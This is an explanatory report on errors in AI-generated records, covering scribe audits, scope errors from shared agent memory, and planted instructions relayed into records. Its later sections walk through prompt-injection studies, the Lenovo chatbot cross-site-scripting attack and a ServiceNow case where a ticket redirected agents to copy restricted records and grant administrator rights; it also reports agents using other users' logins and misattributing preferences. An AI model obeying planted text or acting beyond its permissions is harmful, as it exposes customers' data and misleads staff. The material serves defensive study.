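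The conditions favoured the vendors, who produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they hadn't edited them. The Auditor General points out that a vendor could have run the recordings several times or altered the notes, though there is no evidence that any did.

The errors had little effect on which vendors were approved. Accuracy counted for 4% of the points (20 of 530), while a presence in Ontario counted for 30%. A vendor could score zero for accuracy and still pass. Supply Ontario has agreed to set minimum scores but rejects the recommendation to give accuracy more weight.

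### Interviews in social care

The evidence from social care comes from interviews. According to CASCAIDr (2026), a social care advice organisation, researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to 39 social workers and managers at 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. The false mentions of suicidal ideation that CARE describes come from this study, so they are based on what interviewees remembered, not on a check of case files.

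The British Association of Social Workers (BASW) quotes another interviewee, who had seen wrong names or someone's talk about their cat end up on a child's file. The interviewee blamed poor proofreading.

These interviews cannot produce an error rate because nobody counted the entries or compared them with recordings. People are also more likely to remember a striking mistake like the cat than a plausible one, and they cannot report an omission they never noticed. The interviews also don't show whether social workers made fewer mistakes when they typed the records themselves.

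The interviewees' accounts establish that errors have reached official files. The scribe audits cannot show this, because Fox, Taylor and the Ontario evaluators all examined drafts. Better figures may take time. Local Government Lawyer reports that the Institute calls current approaches to evaluating these tools "limited and light-touch".

None of this research covers AI summaries of support tickets, and its error rates may not apply to them. A ticket usually starts as typed text, so there is less room for transcription errors. But if a support agent fixed the problem over the phone and typed only "sorted", the ticket doesn't contain the solution, and a model asked for resolution notes may invent one. An IT department that wants to know its error rate will have to audit its own tickets.

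### How to audit a set of entries

NHS England's guidance requires an organisation that adopts a scribe to get the supplier's error rate and to keep auditing its own records. But Fox and colleagues point out that the guidance gives no standard way to measure that rate. The procedure below draws on the strengths and weaknesses of the studies above.

An evaluation should start with a random sample from the system's log, because letting staff choose which entries to submit will bias the result, as may have happened at UC Davis. The sample should include enough entries from difficult conditions, such as telephone calls, noisy rooms and conversations through an interpreter, to report their error rates separately.

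For a failure rate near 30%, a sample of 115 notes gives a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way, and 320 notes reduce it to five. An auditor needs about 350 notes from each of two products to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 30% and 40%. An auditor needs about 300 notes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of an error that affects 1% of notes. These samples should all be larger if many of the notes come from the same few clinicians.

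The auditor also needs the original source, so the sample has to be chosen before anyone deletes the recordings. The scribe's transcript is a poor substitute for the audio, because if the software misheard a drug name, the same error will appear in both the transcript and the note. For a ticket, the source is the full set of messages and system logs, and the agent may have to explain anything they don't show. Comparing the draft with the filed version shows how many errors the reviewer removed, so both are worth keeping.

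The next step is to decide what to look for. The examples in this table all come from the census.

| Type of error | How to find it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Look for support in the source for each statement | The note mentions disturbed sleep, which nobody discussed |
| Omission | List the important facts in the source, then look for each in the entry | The plan leaves out advice to stay off work |
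| Altered fact | Compare numbers, doses, dates and negatives | A dose of up to two 500 mg tablets becomes 500 mg |
| Wrong status | Check whether each action was an option, a plan or complete | A choice between two antibiotics becomes two prescriptions |
| Wrong person | Check whom each statement concerns | A grandmother's cancer becomes the mother's |
| Wrong place | Check the section that a later reader would open | A temperature taken at home appears among the clinic's measurements |

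To find omissions, an auditor should list the important facts from the source alone, before reading the note. An auditor who reads the note first will tend to accept its account of what was important.

Models can do part of this work. In the census, the model calls for finding and verifying errors cost about $530 for 565 notes. But the process sends full transcripts and notes to two AI companies, so a hospital would need data-protection agreements first. Models are also much better at spotting what is wrong than what is missing. Fox and colleagues describe tests from a companion paper in which AI reviewers had to tell flawed notes from clean ones, with 0.5 being chance. They scored 0.79 to 0.94 when the notes had added or altered content, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. Making a model list the facts first helped, but it still caught only about a quarter of the notes with an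 omission. People should therefore check for omissions themselves, at least in part of the sample.

Reviewers should grade the severity of each error on a written scale with examples, like the one at UC Davis, based on what a later reader might do if they believed the entry. Two people should grade each error independently and record how often they agree before settling their differences, because even trained reviewers vary. When Fox and the independent clinician disagreed with the grades in the census, Fox always rated the error as more serious and the clinician always rated it as less serious. If possible, the sample should include some entries written by people, graded under the same rules by reviewers who don't know which are which. Without this comparison, the audit cannot show whether the tool has made the records better or worse.

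Before anyone sees the entries, the audit team should write down how it will judge them, including whether a reasonable inference counts as an error, whether a fact in the wrong section counts as missing, and what reviewers do when they are unsure. The simplest way to avoid a misleading headline figure is to report two rates, one for any error that a colleague would want corrected and one for errors that could change a decision. The team should state the denominator for each, since a rate per sentence and a rate per note can differ by a factor of more than 20. The report should also list any type of error that nobody looked for, so that readers don't assume there were none.

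Buyers can ask vendors for the same details. Fox and colleagues describe a vendor that advertised a 90.2% rate for capturing information but counted a missing item as a defect only if it was major or critical.

Scribe companies update their products often, so audits need repeating. If the measured error rate changes, the cause may be the product, a new reviewer, or a new version of the model doing the checking. Regrading a few dozen entries from the previous audit each time will help distinguish changes in the product from changes in the grading.

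## Entries that were right for one user and mislead the next

Checking entries against their sources will not catch scope errors, such as using one user's definition of "last year" for another user. Yang and colleagues, who gave this example, also described how such errors happen and tested a way to prevent them.

### How one user's convention reaches another

Yang and colleagues break the process into three steps. After serving a user, the agent writes something about the exchange to a shared store. When another user makes a request, the agent reads whatever the store returns for it. It then answers using both the request and what it has read. Let S be the store, u the first user, x their request and y the agent's answer. Let v be the later user and x′ their request. Leaving out any actions the agent takes along the way, the steps are:

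- Write: S⁺ = W(S, u, x, y)
- Read: z = R(S⁺, v, x′)
- Answer: y′ = f(v, x′, z)

The condition can get lost at each step. The write step may store the definition of "last year" without recording who wanted it. The read step may select that entry because the later question has almost the same wording. The answer step then receives a definition that seems to apply to everyone.

Yang and colleagues test whether an entry caused an error by running the later request with the entry (S⁺) and without it (S), keeping everything else the same. If the answer is wrong with the entry and right without it, they attribute the error to the entry. An organisation can do the same by removing a suspect article from a copy of its knowledge base and rerunning last month's questions. It should run each version several times, because a model's answers can vary even when nothing has changed.

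### Meaning, data and procedure

Yang and colleagues sort these conventions by what they change, and some change the meaning of a request. For a clinical dashboard, one user asked the agent for the most frequent lab tests and told it to count microbiology cultures as lab tests. The next user asked for the most frequent lab tests without mentioning cultures and got a list that included them.

Other conventions transform the data. A user wanted a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". Someone else later asked how many visits another patient had made, and the agent answered "nonzero" instead of "1".

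A convention can also change how the agent works out an answer. In a simulated Slack workspace, the agent excluded messages with links from a count because they were usually automated, and the user approved. When a later user asked for a ranking by total messages, the agent excluded them again. Anyone who asks "how many" and gets "nonzero" will notice that something is wrong, but this ranking looks normal.

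### What happened in the experiment

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 conventions and paired each with up to three later tasks, all of which the agent could do correctly without the convention. Twenty-five conventions concerned two databases of intensive-care records, MIMIC-III and eICU, where the agent answers questions by writing code and stores its past solutions for reuse. The other nine concerned the Slack-style workspace, where the agent sees all earlier conversations. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

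The table gives the share of later runs that the earlier convention changed, first with raw entries and then with entries that a model cleaned before storage.

| | Meaning | Data transformation | Procedure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59% → 28% | 69% → 47% | 44% → 41% | 60% → 41% |
| eICU | 89% → 63% | 67% → 7% | 64% → 50% | 71% → 33% |
| Slack-style workspace | 83% → 0% | 20% → 7% | 67% → 7% | 57% → 6% |

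These rates apply only once the agent has retrieved an unsuitable entry, and they don't measure how often that happens in practice. The database agent's store held only five entries, of which it retrieved four, and the researchers chose later questions that resembled the earlier ones. In a store with thousands of entries, an agent might rarely retrieve the unsuitable one. To estimate the overall rate, an organisation would have to multiply a figure like these by the share of requests for which the agent retrieves such an entry.

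Wrong answers and missing answers both count towards the rates, but wrong answers do more harm. A user who gets no answer knows to try again, whereas a wrong count looks like a right one, and the user may file it in a report. With the raw entries, 98% of the eICU failures were wrong answers. In MIMIC-III, which has a more complex structure, the borrowed code often broke, and 41% of the failures produced no answer. Overall, the raw entries led to wrong answers in about 69% of eICU runs and 35% of MIMIC-III runs.

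### Why cleaning the text was not enough

The cleaner was GPT-4o, instructed to keep the core task and remove anything that suited only the original user. If it could not separate the two, the system stored nothing. This worked well in the Slack-style workspace because the store contained only conversation, so a user's convention was gone once the text describing it was deleted.

The cleaner did not change the code stored in the database entries. In one case, a user asked for the size of the change in a patient's breathing rate, without a plus or minus sign. The cleaner removed that preference from the stored question, but the stored code still subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. A later user asked for the change between the first and last readings and got 26, when the correct answer was −1. Cleaning the text also could not fix the fact that the code was a poor way to calculate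 what the first user wanted, since the size of a change of −1 is 1, not 26.

A rounding rule may be in a single line of code, where a more thorough cleaner could find it. A procedure can shape the whole program, which probably explains why cleaning did so little about procedural conventions in the databases. Yang and colleagues also think the agent copied old code more often in MIMIC-III because writing new code for it was harder. That would explain why data transformations remained after cleaning much more often there than in eICU.

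Cleaning may help less in practice than it did in the test. The cleaner's instructions gave examples of what to remove, including rounding, dates shortened to the month and "zero/nonzero" answers, and several of the test conventions were of these kinds. An organisation can't list its staff's conventions in advance. Yang and colleagues also didn't measure how much useful material the cleaner removed.

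### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o is now an old model, so its results may overstate the problem. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, tested 20 models from ten families and found all of them susceptible to stored content, at rates from 20% to 100%. But GPT-4o was one of the 20, and most of the others dated from 2024 and 2025. Wang also planted the content deliberately, so the rates don't show how often ordinary use causes trouble.

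Wang found that a planted preference still affected every answer ten turns later on every model tested for this, while some models corrected planted false facts. This makes sense because a model's training data contradicts the claim that Lyon is the capital of France, but nothing in that data can show that a preferred date format belongs to someone else.

In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, with stored logins for simulated apps. The shared store returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps a task required. But two models working from ordinary notes in that store used someone else's login in only three of 150 runs.

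The researchers then replaced the user's login for one app with another person's, under a heading that presented it as the user's own. All seven models used it, in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. When the user's login was restored beside the other one, the two models retested almost stopped making the mistake. Recent models therefore seem able to pick the right entry when they have a choice, but will use the wrong one if it is all they have. These results may understate the risk from conventions, such as a definition of "last year", because they lack the clue that a mismatched username can provide in a login.

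Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing conventions in *Learning from Others, Acting for You*. They gave four models, including Gemini 3 Flash, other users' preferences, labelled them as such and told the models not to let them override the current user's. The models still wrongly applied another user's preference in about 3.4% of the failed tasks where they had seen such preferences. The highest rate was 10.7%, for one model on coding tasks. One agent ordered a hot milk tea because another user had once done so, although the current user's stored preference was extra ice. It then attributed the choice to the current user.

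These rates are far lower than GPT-4o's, but they cover only failed tasks and labelled entries. Nobody appears to have repeated the original experiment, which used unlabelled conventions, on the newest models.

### From one ticket to general advice

People make scope errors too. Suppose, as in the earlier example, a support agent fixes an employee's connection by turning off a security check on one laptop. The agent knows that this laptop holds no customer data and that IT will replace it within a month. The resolution notes record only that turning off the check restored the connection, which is true. A colleague with a similar ticket reads the notes and turns off the check on a laptop full of customer records.

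Turning the ticket into a knowledge article makes this more likely. An article is supposed to describe a general problem and its solution, so the person or model drafting it has a reason to remove details about one employee and one laptop. Those details may be what made the fix safe.

*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (Dhanyamraju and Raghav, 2026) describes a system at the software company SAP that takes notes saved by developers' coding assistants and, with the developer's approval, rewrites them as questions and answers for other teams' assistants. By July 2026, it had turned 900 contributions into 1,144 entries. Each entry can include caveats, and the system drops fragments that have too little context. But Dhanyamraju and Raghav acknowledge that the model rewriting the notes did not solve the original problem, see every constraint or test whether the advice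 works elsewhere. They have not yet measured how the entries affect later work.

A knowledge article should link to the ticket it came from so that readers can check the original. In tests reported in *Org-Agent* (2026), most systems that condense past exchanges into memories answered questions across users less accurately than a simple keyword search did. One scored 29.0%, compared with 37.7% for the search. The paper attributes this to condensing, which removes details needed to interpret a record.

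### Scope fields

Removing a convention from an entry prevents its misuse, but also makes it unavailable to people who need it. The alternative is to keep it and state where it applies. For the laptop, the entry could include these fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Applies to | This employee's laptop only |
| Conditions | No customer data on the laptop |
| Other cases | Ask the security team first |
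| Valid until | The laptop's replacement, or 31 March at the latest |
| Check before reuse | Does the security check still block the connection? |

Software should treat an entry with empty fields as valid only for its original case. Otherwise, staff who skip the form will publish general advice without meaning to. The drawbacks are that filling in the fields takes time and that some good advice will stay hidden because nobody filled them in.

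The logins provide evidence that such labels work. In a comparison by So and colleagues, adding the owner's name to otherwise identical notes about a login reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. The position of the name may matter. Claude Sonnet 5 used the wrong login in 28 of 35 runs when the name was in a tag at the end of the line, but in only three when it was in a field at the start. Another model ignored an end tag and bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card, and the benchmark marked the task as a success. A support entry should therefore begin with something like "For this laptop only". Opening words are also more likely than a separate field to survive copying.

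When all the stored logins belonged to the user, notes that named owners reduced the number of successful tasks by three to five per model. The names may not be the cause, because agents were just as cautious with unnamed notes written in the same narrative style. A plain owner field at the start of the line did not make agents use stored logins less.

In tests where the owner field falsely named the current user, one model used the wrong login in 32 of 35 runs and another did so in 30 of 35. The system should therefore take the owner's name from the authenticated session and not let a model guess it.

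A general warning to be careful is a poor substitute for specific fields. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, told a model to use memories only when appropriate. This helped when a memory conflicted with evidence, but performance on tasks that called for the user's valid preferences fell by 13% to 21%. Asking the model "Are you sure?" made it worse at these tasks. Buyers may not see this trade-off in published scores. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), existing tests reward an agent for following stored preferences but not for correctly declining to follow them.

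### Expiry dates and checks before reuse

An expiry date limits how long an outdated entry can mislead people, but it also removes entries that are still correct. Suppose 2% of the remaining valid entries become outdated each month. After a year, 0.98¹², or about 78%, are still valid, so a one-year limit would remove about 78 valid entries for every 22 outdated ones. Hiding an expired entry until someone has checked it is usually better than deleting it. Temporary workarounds need much shorter limits than office addresses.

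GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, has a memory feature that deletes any entry nobody has used for 28 days. GitHub says successful use may restart the 28-day period, so frequently used entries can remain. But the rule would delete instructions for a yearly task before anyone needed them again.

Showing readers an entry's date may not be enough to make them check whether it still applies. Nakayashiki (2026), in *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, gave agents six stored memories and let them check the sources of two. One memory recorded a failed discount and a ban on reusing it, but a later record had withdrawn the ban. Six models checked that memory's source in about one run in five, and 77% of their decisions followed the outdated ban. Displaying the date of each memory's latest source record did not materially change what the agents checked. *STALE* (2026) reports that models can recognise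 a memory as outdated and still not act on the update.

Checks helped when they were directed at the memory that mattered. When Nakayashiki's software used one of the same two checks on the outdated ban, decisions that matched the current record rose from 34 to 145 out of 150. Ten other models also improved. This test relied on knowing which memory mattered, and a real system would not have that information. But in a related test, instructing agents in one sentence to prefer memories that state a limit worked about as well. An organisation can similarly require checks on entries that permit or forbid something important, but not on minor tips.

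Entries are easiest to check when their sources are easy to consult. Copilot stores each fact about a code repository with references to the lines that support it, and is prompted to read those lines before using the fact (GitHub, 2026). In a trial, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. The difference gives some idea of what a team would lose by banning reuse altogether.

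Checking a stored fact against the code can show that it is still true, but not always that it suits the task. GitHub's *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users* (2026) therefore overstates what the check does when it says that Copilot never uses stale or inaccurate context. For personal preferences, GitHub's documentation says only that Copilot "uses its best judgment". There may be nothing comparable to check a support ticket against, so someone would have to test the fix again or ask the person who wrote it.

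### Separate stores

The most reliable way to stop one user's entries from reaching another is to store each user's entries separately. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends dividing an agent's memory by session, user, customer organisation, agent or group, as the work requires, and allowing sharing only as a deliberate exception. Software should enforce the division, because *PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) found that even leading models do not reliably restrict information to the users entitled to it. In experiments described in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, dividing the store, filtering entries by owner and checking ownership after retrieval could each prevent disclosure to the wrong user.

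Keeping each user's memories in a separate store does not stop a model from applying one of them to a topic where it doesn't belong. *PersistBench* (2026) tested 18 models and found that memories about a user's education improperly influenced answers to health questions in 61% of cases, the highest rate for any pair of topics.

Keeping each user's entries separate also leaves some users with nothing to draw on. When So and colleagues kept only the entries that a model attributed to the current user, misuse stopped, but the agent had no stored logins for 44 to 48 of 60 tasks. Hu and colleagues found that agents got 2.35 to 4.10 percentage points more steps right on web tasks when they could use other users' procedures as well as their own user's. For one model, this benefit fell from 4.10 points when users had no experience of a website to nothing when almost all of them did. Separate stores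 are therefore likely to disadvantage new staff more than experienced staff.

Hu and colleagues share procedures between users but keep preferences private. Their system replaces personal details in a procedure with blanks, which the agent fills from the current user's own store. On average, this did better than keeping everything separate in all three of their benchmarks, though sometimes only slightly. It depends on telling general procedures from local ones, and procedures were what Yang and colleagues' cleaner handled worst in the databases. A sensible default for a support desk is to keep each customer's workarounds with that customer, and to move one into the shared knowledge base only after someone who knows the other customers' systems confirms that it works there.

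## Planted instructions that pass through a model into a record

Workarounds and conventions usually reach the wrong case by accident, but an outsider can put text into a record on purpose by placing it where one of the organisation's models will read it. Outsiders can do this through customer emails, supplier documents, web forms and support chats, because these exist to let them write to the organisation.

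In the earlier example, a phone number planted in a customer's email reached a support ticket, where nothing showed that it came from outside. A model can cause this by repeating a planted claim as fact, even if it doesn't obey any planted instruction. When a model passes planted content on to its reader as if it were real, this is called relay.

An ordinary accuracy audit will not measure this risk, because an attacker chooses both the claim and the wording and can keep trying. Incident records may not help much either. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the 7,714 incidents that OWASP checked for its 2026 list of risks would not, on their own, have put prompt injection in the top ten. OWASP thinks the number of prompt injection incidents is low because security teams work hard to prevent these attacks. Another possible reason is that a planted phone number looks like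 an ordinary mistake, so nobody reports it as an attack.

### Relay to a person

Brooker (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Aviation NOTAM Assessment*, measured how planted text passes through a model, using the notices that warn pilots about closed runways, broken navigation aids and other hazards. Each notice, or NOTAM, gives the hazard both as a code and in abbreviated plain language. If an attacker changes only the plain language, the notice still passes the usual checks on format and sender. The study covers only the step from planted text to what a model tells its reader, because it did not involve a shared record.

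Brooker took 40 real notices from a US government feed and added false claims in the same clipped style, such as an early reopening or an exemption for some operators. Seven models then assessed the safety of the airports. Without any special defence, the models relayed planted content in between 6% (Claude Opus 5.5) and 40% (GPT-6 Luna) of attacked outputs, and in none of 60 clean notices.

All seven models also gave some verdicts that were too mild. In one case, the code marked a runway in Atlanta as closed, and the planted text stated that the airport had cancelled the closure. Claude Opus 5.5 pointed out that a cancellation normally needs a separate notice and advised checking the runway's status before relying on it, but still rated the airport green, with no restrictions. A pilot who read the whole answer would see that advice, but it would be lost in software that used only the rating.

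In an earlier phase, Brooker used planted text with obvious signs of tampering, and three of the four commercial models tested rejected or flagged it in 87% to 97% of outputs. Crude attacks like these make the commercial models look much safer than subtler ones do, so an organisation that tests its own assistant should write the planted text in the style of its real tickets or emails.

Even a low rate offers limited protection against someone who can try again. Claude Opus 5.5 relayed planted content in five of 80 attacked outputs. If every attempt had an independent chance of 5 in 80, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeded would be:

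1 − (1 − 5/80)²⁰ ≈ 0.72

Success depends on the wording, so attempts are not really independent. The five relays came from only four of the 24 planted texts. An attacker who repeats a poor wording will do worse than the formula predicts, and one who finds a good wording will do better.

These rates are rough. Brooker ran each test once, and two other models judged whether an output relayed the planted text. An output counted only if both judges marked it as a relay, which probably makes the figures too low. For GPT-6 Luna, one judge marked 56 of 80 outputs as relays and the other marked 32.

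### When the verdict is right but the planted claim remains

An output can give the correct risk level and still repeat a planted claim. This was common in the earlier phase, which used invented notices and two open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models relayed planted content in 76% of attacked outputs, and in 58% of those the risk level was still sound. Most of the planted content was false authority, such as a regulation or exemption that did not exist. One model correctly reported that a control tower's radio frequency was out of service, rated the problem as high risk, and then recommended briefing all pilots on a fictitious exemption.

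Two professional pilots labelled a sample of these outputs without knowing which ones involved an attack. One counted 25% of the attacked outputs as failures, and the other counted 80%. They disagreed mainly about outputs that passed on the planted text but still gave a sound safety assessment. The stricter pilot thought that giving a crew an invented permission was enough to count as a failure. The other accepted such an output if the planted text did not make the safety assessment worse.

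To check whether the more lenient pilot had missed the planted text, Brooker showed both pilots eight of the cases again with the text marked. The stricter pilot changed no labels, and the other changed only two. The stricter pilot also failed 35% of the outputs that involved no attack, for errors such as invented facts, so the attacks account for about 45 of the 80 percentage points.

The stricter standard makes more sense for a shared record, because later readers often use only part of an entry. A pilot receives the verdict and the false exemption together. But if a colleague copies the sentence about the exemption into another file, or a search tool retrieves only that paragraph, the next reader sees the false exemption without the correct verdict.

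### Giving coded fields priority over free text

Brooker's simplest defence was a rule in the model's instructions that the plain-language text was untrusted and could not cancel or override the condition in the notice's own code. The model had to list any contradictory text as an anomaly and leave it out of the briefing. It was not supposed to flag ordinary remarks, such as those about braking conditions or wildlife.

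Brooker finalized the wording of the rule, then wrote a second set of 12 planted texts and used them in 40 attacks on each model. The table gives the results for that set and the number of clean notices each model flagged when following the rule.

| Model | Relayed, without → with rule (of 40) | Verdict too mild, without → with rule (of 40) | Clean notices flagged with rule (of 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
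| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1 → 0 | 6 → 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 7 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 34 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 3 → 0 | 2 → 0 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16 → 0 | 11 → 0 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 → 0 | 8 → 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (open-weight) | 11 → 4 | 12 → 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b (open-weight) | 16 → 4 | 14 → 7 | 5 of 59 |

The rule, only a few sentences long, removed both problems in all five commercial models. That is a strong result, though Brooker wrote both the rule and the attacks. Nobody has yet tested the rule against an attacker who keeps changing the text until an attack works.

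For the open-weight models, a more reliable partial safeguard is an ordinary program that looks up the minimum severity for each code, without reading the free text, and raises any verdict below it. Planted text then can't make a verdict milder than the code allows. But the program doesn't stop the model from relaying planted text, so a false exemption can still appear beside the correct verdict.

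The rule's drawback is false alarms. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 57% of clean notices and GPT-6 Luna flagged 18%. Most of these flags concerned real oddities in the data, but someone would still have to read them. With the rule in place, neither of the two Claude models fell for any of the attacks in the table, but only Claude Haiku 5.5 raised false alarms, so a buyer cannot predict how often a model will raise false alarms from how well it resists attacks. Before Brooker added the rule, both Claude models flagged every clean notice.

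False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose one customer email in 1,000 contains planted text. A model that flags 18% of clean emails will raise about 180 false alarms for each attack, and staff may stop reading the alerts. Even a model that flagged none of 60 clean notices in a test could have a real false-alarm rate of almost 5%, or about 50 per 1,000 emails. An organisation needs to test the model on several hundred of its own clean emails before it can rely on a low rate.

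Brooker also tried a filter that searched the free text for suspicious phrases and told the model what it had found. When the filter missed an attack, it reported that there was no conflict, and six of the seven models then flagged fewer attacks than they did with the rule alone. Qwen3.8-27B flagged 11 of 40, down from 23. The models apparently took the message to mean that the text was safe. A filter like this should report matches and otherwise add nothing to the prompt.

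### Applying the rule to a support ticket

A support ticket combines coded fields, such as status, customer and device, with free text from emails and calls. The free text should not be able to change a coded field or permit something the field forbids. If the two disagree, the model should leave the free-text claim out of its notes and send the disagreement to a person.

| Coded field | Claim in a customer's email | What should happen |
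|---|---|---|
| Refund account: verified by finance | The customer has a new account | Refunds go to the verified account until finance changes it |
| Device: on security hold | The security team has lifted the hold | The hold stays until the security team removes it |
| Caller: identity not verified | The caller passed the checks last week | Staff repeat the checks |

Software can enforce some of this without relying on the model. For example, if the device field is set to "on security hold", the ticket system can block the ticket from being closed as resolved, regardless of the model's summary.

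International aviation rules already prevent a new notice from cancelling its own coded condition, but a support desk has to decide for itself which fields have authority and who can change them. If customers can set a ticket's priority on a web form, an attacker can set it too. The same is true of any field a model fills in from the customer's email. Letting such a field override the free text would protect the attacker's version.

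The free text will also sometimes be right. If a customer emails that the connection has failed again, a ticket marked "resolved" is out of date. A disagreement between the email and the ticket should therefore go to a person, because a model that quietly discarded the email would leave the new failure out of the record.

The rule cannot help with a claim that no field contradicts, such as the phone number for refunds. For phone numbers, web links and bank details, the software can insert approved values from the company's directory and block any others in text that staff will act on. No such list exists for repair instructions, so someone has to check where they came from. The rule also fails when an attacker changes both the field and the text, because the two then agree. For that case, Brooker recommends human oversight and checks against other sources.

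### Falsified compliance documents

Some organisations use models to fill in coded fields. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026) tested how planted text affects this task. Five models produced structured documents, including chemical hazard summaries, maintenance orders and customs forms, from invented source material. The attacks succeeded in 65.1% of 3,000 trials.

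That average overstates the risk from a planted document, especially for an organisation using a current model. Three of the five models were small open-weight ones, and the attacks succeeded against those in 84% to 90% of trials, compared with 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model. In half the trials, the malicious instruction was in the request itself, where a model is more likely to follow it. When the instruction was in the source document, the average success rate across all five models was 57.0%.

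The results varied by kind of attack. Claude Sonnet never obeyed a planted order to override its instructions, but it accepted 45% of attempts to replace a true fact with a false one. GPT-4o obeyed 30% of the override orders and accepted every false fact. Watson and colleagues suggest that a falsification looks like a normal request, since users often tell models to correct wrong information. The models in Brooker's study similarly rejected text that looked like an attack but often repeated a plausible claim about a runway.

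Planted text can also make a model leave information out. This worked in 27% of trials with maintenance orders and 78% of those with quality-control reports. Watson and colleagues recommend checking important facts against more than one source, which would help with both falsified and missing information.

A model that detects an attack can still put its warning in the wrong place. In one trial, a supplier's document contained an instruction to change a quoted price to one cent. Claude Sonnet used the real total, $11,040, and wrote a warning in the document's field for compliance flags. A program that reads that field might reject the supplier or misinterpret the warning. In another trial, Claude Sonnet warned about a suspicious confidential section but disclosed the section's reference number in the warning. Warnings should go to a separate queue for staff and describe the planted text without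 quoting it.

Such warnings may also have inflated the success rates slightly. The researchers used software to search the outputs for known signs of each attack, so a warning that repeated one of those signs could have counted as a success.

### When the browser runs the entry

In August 2025, researchers at the technology news site Cybernews described a flaw in Lena, Lenovo's customer-service chatbot. A reply from the chatbot could run as code when a support agent later opened the chat.

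Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) describes an attack that began with a message combining an ordinary product question with instructions for formatting the answer. The chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, followed the instructions and included web-page code in its reply. Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history. If the attacker then asked for a human, the support agent's browser would load the conversation and run the code.

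The code could send the agent's session cookie to the attacker. A website uses a session cookie to recognise someone who has already logged in, so whoever has the cookie may be able to use the account without a password. Cybernews says that an attacker could then have read other customers' chats. It also suggests that the flaw might have let an attacker run commands on Lenovo's computers, but the researchers did not try this.

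The researchers found the flaw on 22 July and reported it the same day, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*. Lenovo acknowledged the report on 6 August and had dealt with the flaw by 18 August. The company said the early warning had let it act without putting customers at risk.

Security engineers call this kind of flaw stored cross-site scripting. A browser receives a web page as text, in which certain characters, such as angle brackets, mark some parts as instructions. If a record system inserts an entry into a page without neutralising those characters, the browser treats any code in the entry as part of the page. "Stored" means the code stays in the record and can run each time someone opens it. It runs with the reader's access, which in a support system is usually much greater than the customer's.

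Developers can easily overlook a model's reply, because it comes from the company's own software. But a customer can influence what the model writes, and in Lenovo's case could get it to write code. OWASP therefore advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check its output before passing it to another system.

### Displaying entries safely

The main defence is output encoding. Before showing an entry, the software replaces each character that has a special meaning, such as an angle bracket, with a code that the browser displays as ordinary text. Readers still see the bracket, but it no longer starts an instruction.

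PortSwigger's *How to prevent XSS* recommends encoding data on output. One reason to wait until then is that the right encoding depends on where the text is going. A web page and a database query need different protection, and the developers of the system that files an entry can't predict every place it will later appear. Encoding on display also protects readers from harmful entries already in the record, such as old conversations that can still contain code after a company repairs its chatbot.

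Staff usually want some formatting, such as bold text and lists, so a system can't display everything as plain characters. It can allow a short list of harmless formats and remove the rest, which is safer than trying to list every dangerous one. A Content Security Policy can also limit the sources from which a page may load scripts and images. OWASP's *Cross Site Scripting Prevention Cheat Sheet* warns that no single technique is enough.

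An entry can leak information without running any code. If it includes an image stored on an attacker's server, the reader's browser may request the image as soon as the entry opens. The address in that request can contain text that the model copied from the record. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition of OWASP's list now covers software that fetches outside content automatically. The list also covers terminals, the text windows where engineers type commands and often read logs, because some character sequences can control what a terminal displays. A record system should block images from outside addresses, and an organisation's map of its write paths should include every program that displays the entries.

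Session cookies should also have a setting called HttpOnly, which prevents code in a page from reading them and would stop the theft that Cybernews described. SecureFlag's *Cross-Site Scripting* points out that the code can still act as the user while the page is open. It could change a ticket, for example. HttpOnly limits the damage from a flaw in the display but does not replace encoding.

OWASP moved improper output handling, the weakness behind the Lenovo flaw, from fifth place to tenth in 2026. Invicti attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. The remedies are well established. The Lenovo attack also involved prompt injection, but displaying the chatbot's output safely would have stopped the code from running even if customers could still manipulate the chatbot.

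### When another model reads the ticket

Encoding protects a browser but has little effect on a model, which can read planted instructions as plain words. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni described how text in a support ticket could redirect AI agents in ServiceNow's software.

Aaron Costello, then AppOmni's head of security research, set up one agent that categorised tickets and another that could read, create and change records. Costello then used an account with few permissions to create a ticket with instructions in its description. When an administrator asked the first agent to deal with the ticket, it followed the instructions and had the second agent copy the contents of a restricted ticket into Costello's ticket, where the low-permission account could read them.

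The attack worked because the agents normally run with the permissions of the person who starts the task. The ticket's author could not open the restricted record, but the administrator's agents could. In other tests, Costello got agents to send record contents by email and to give administrator rights to an account. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to make this clearer. AppOmni agrees that the attack depended on settings that customers control, but several of those settings were on by default. Agents published to the same chat channel automatically joined one team and could find each other, often without the administrator knowing. A customer could therefore be exposed without having chosen those settings, and should check them.

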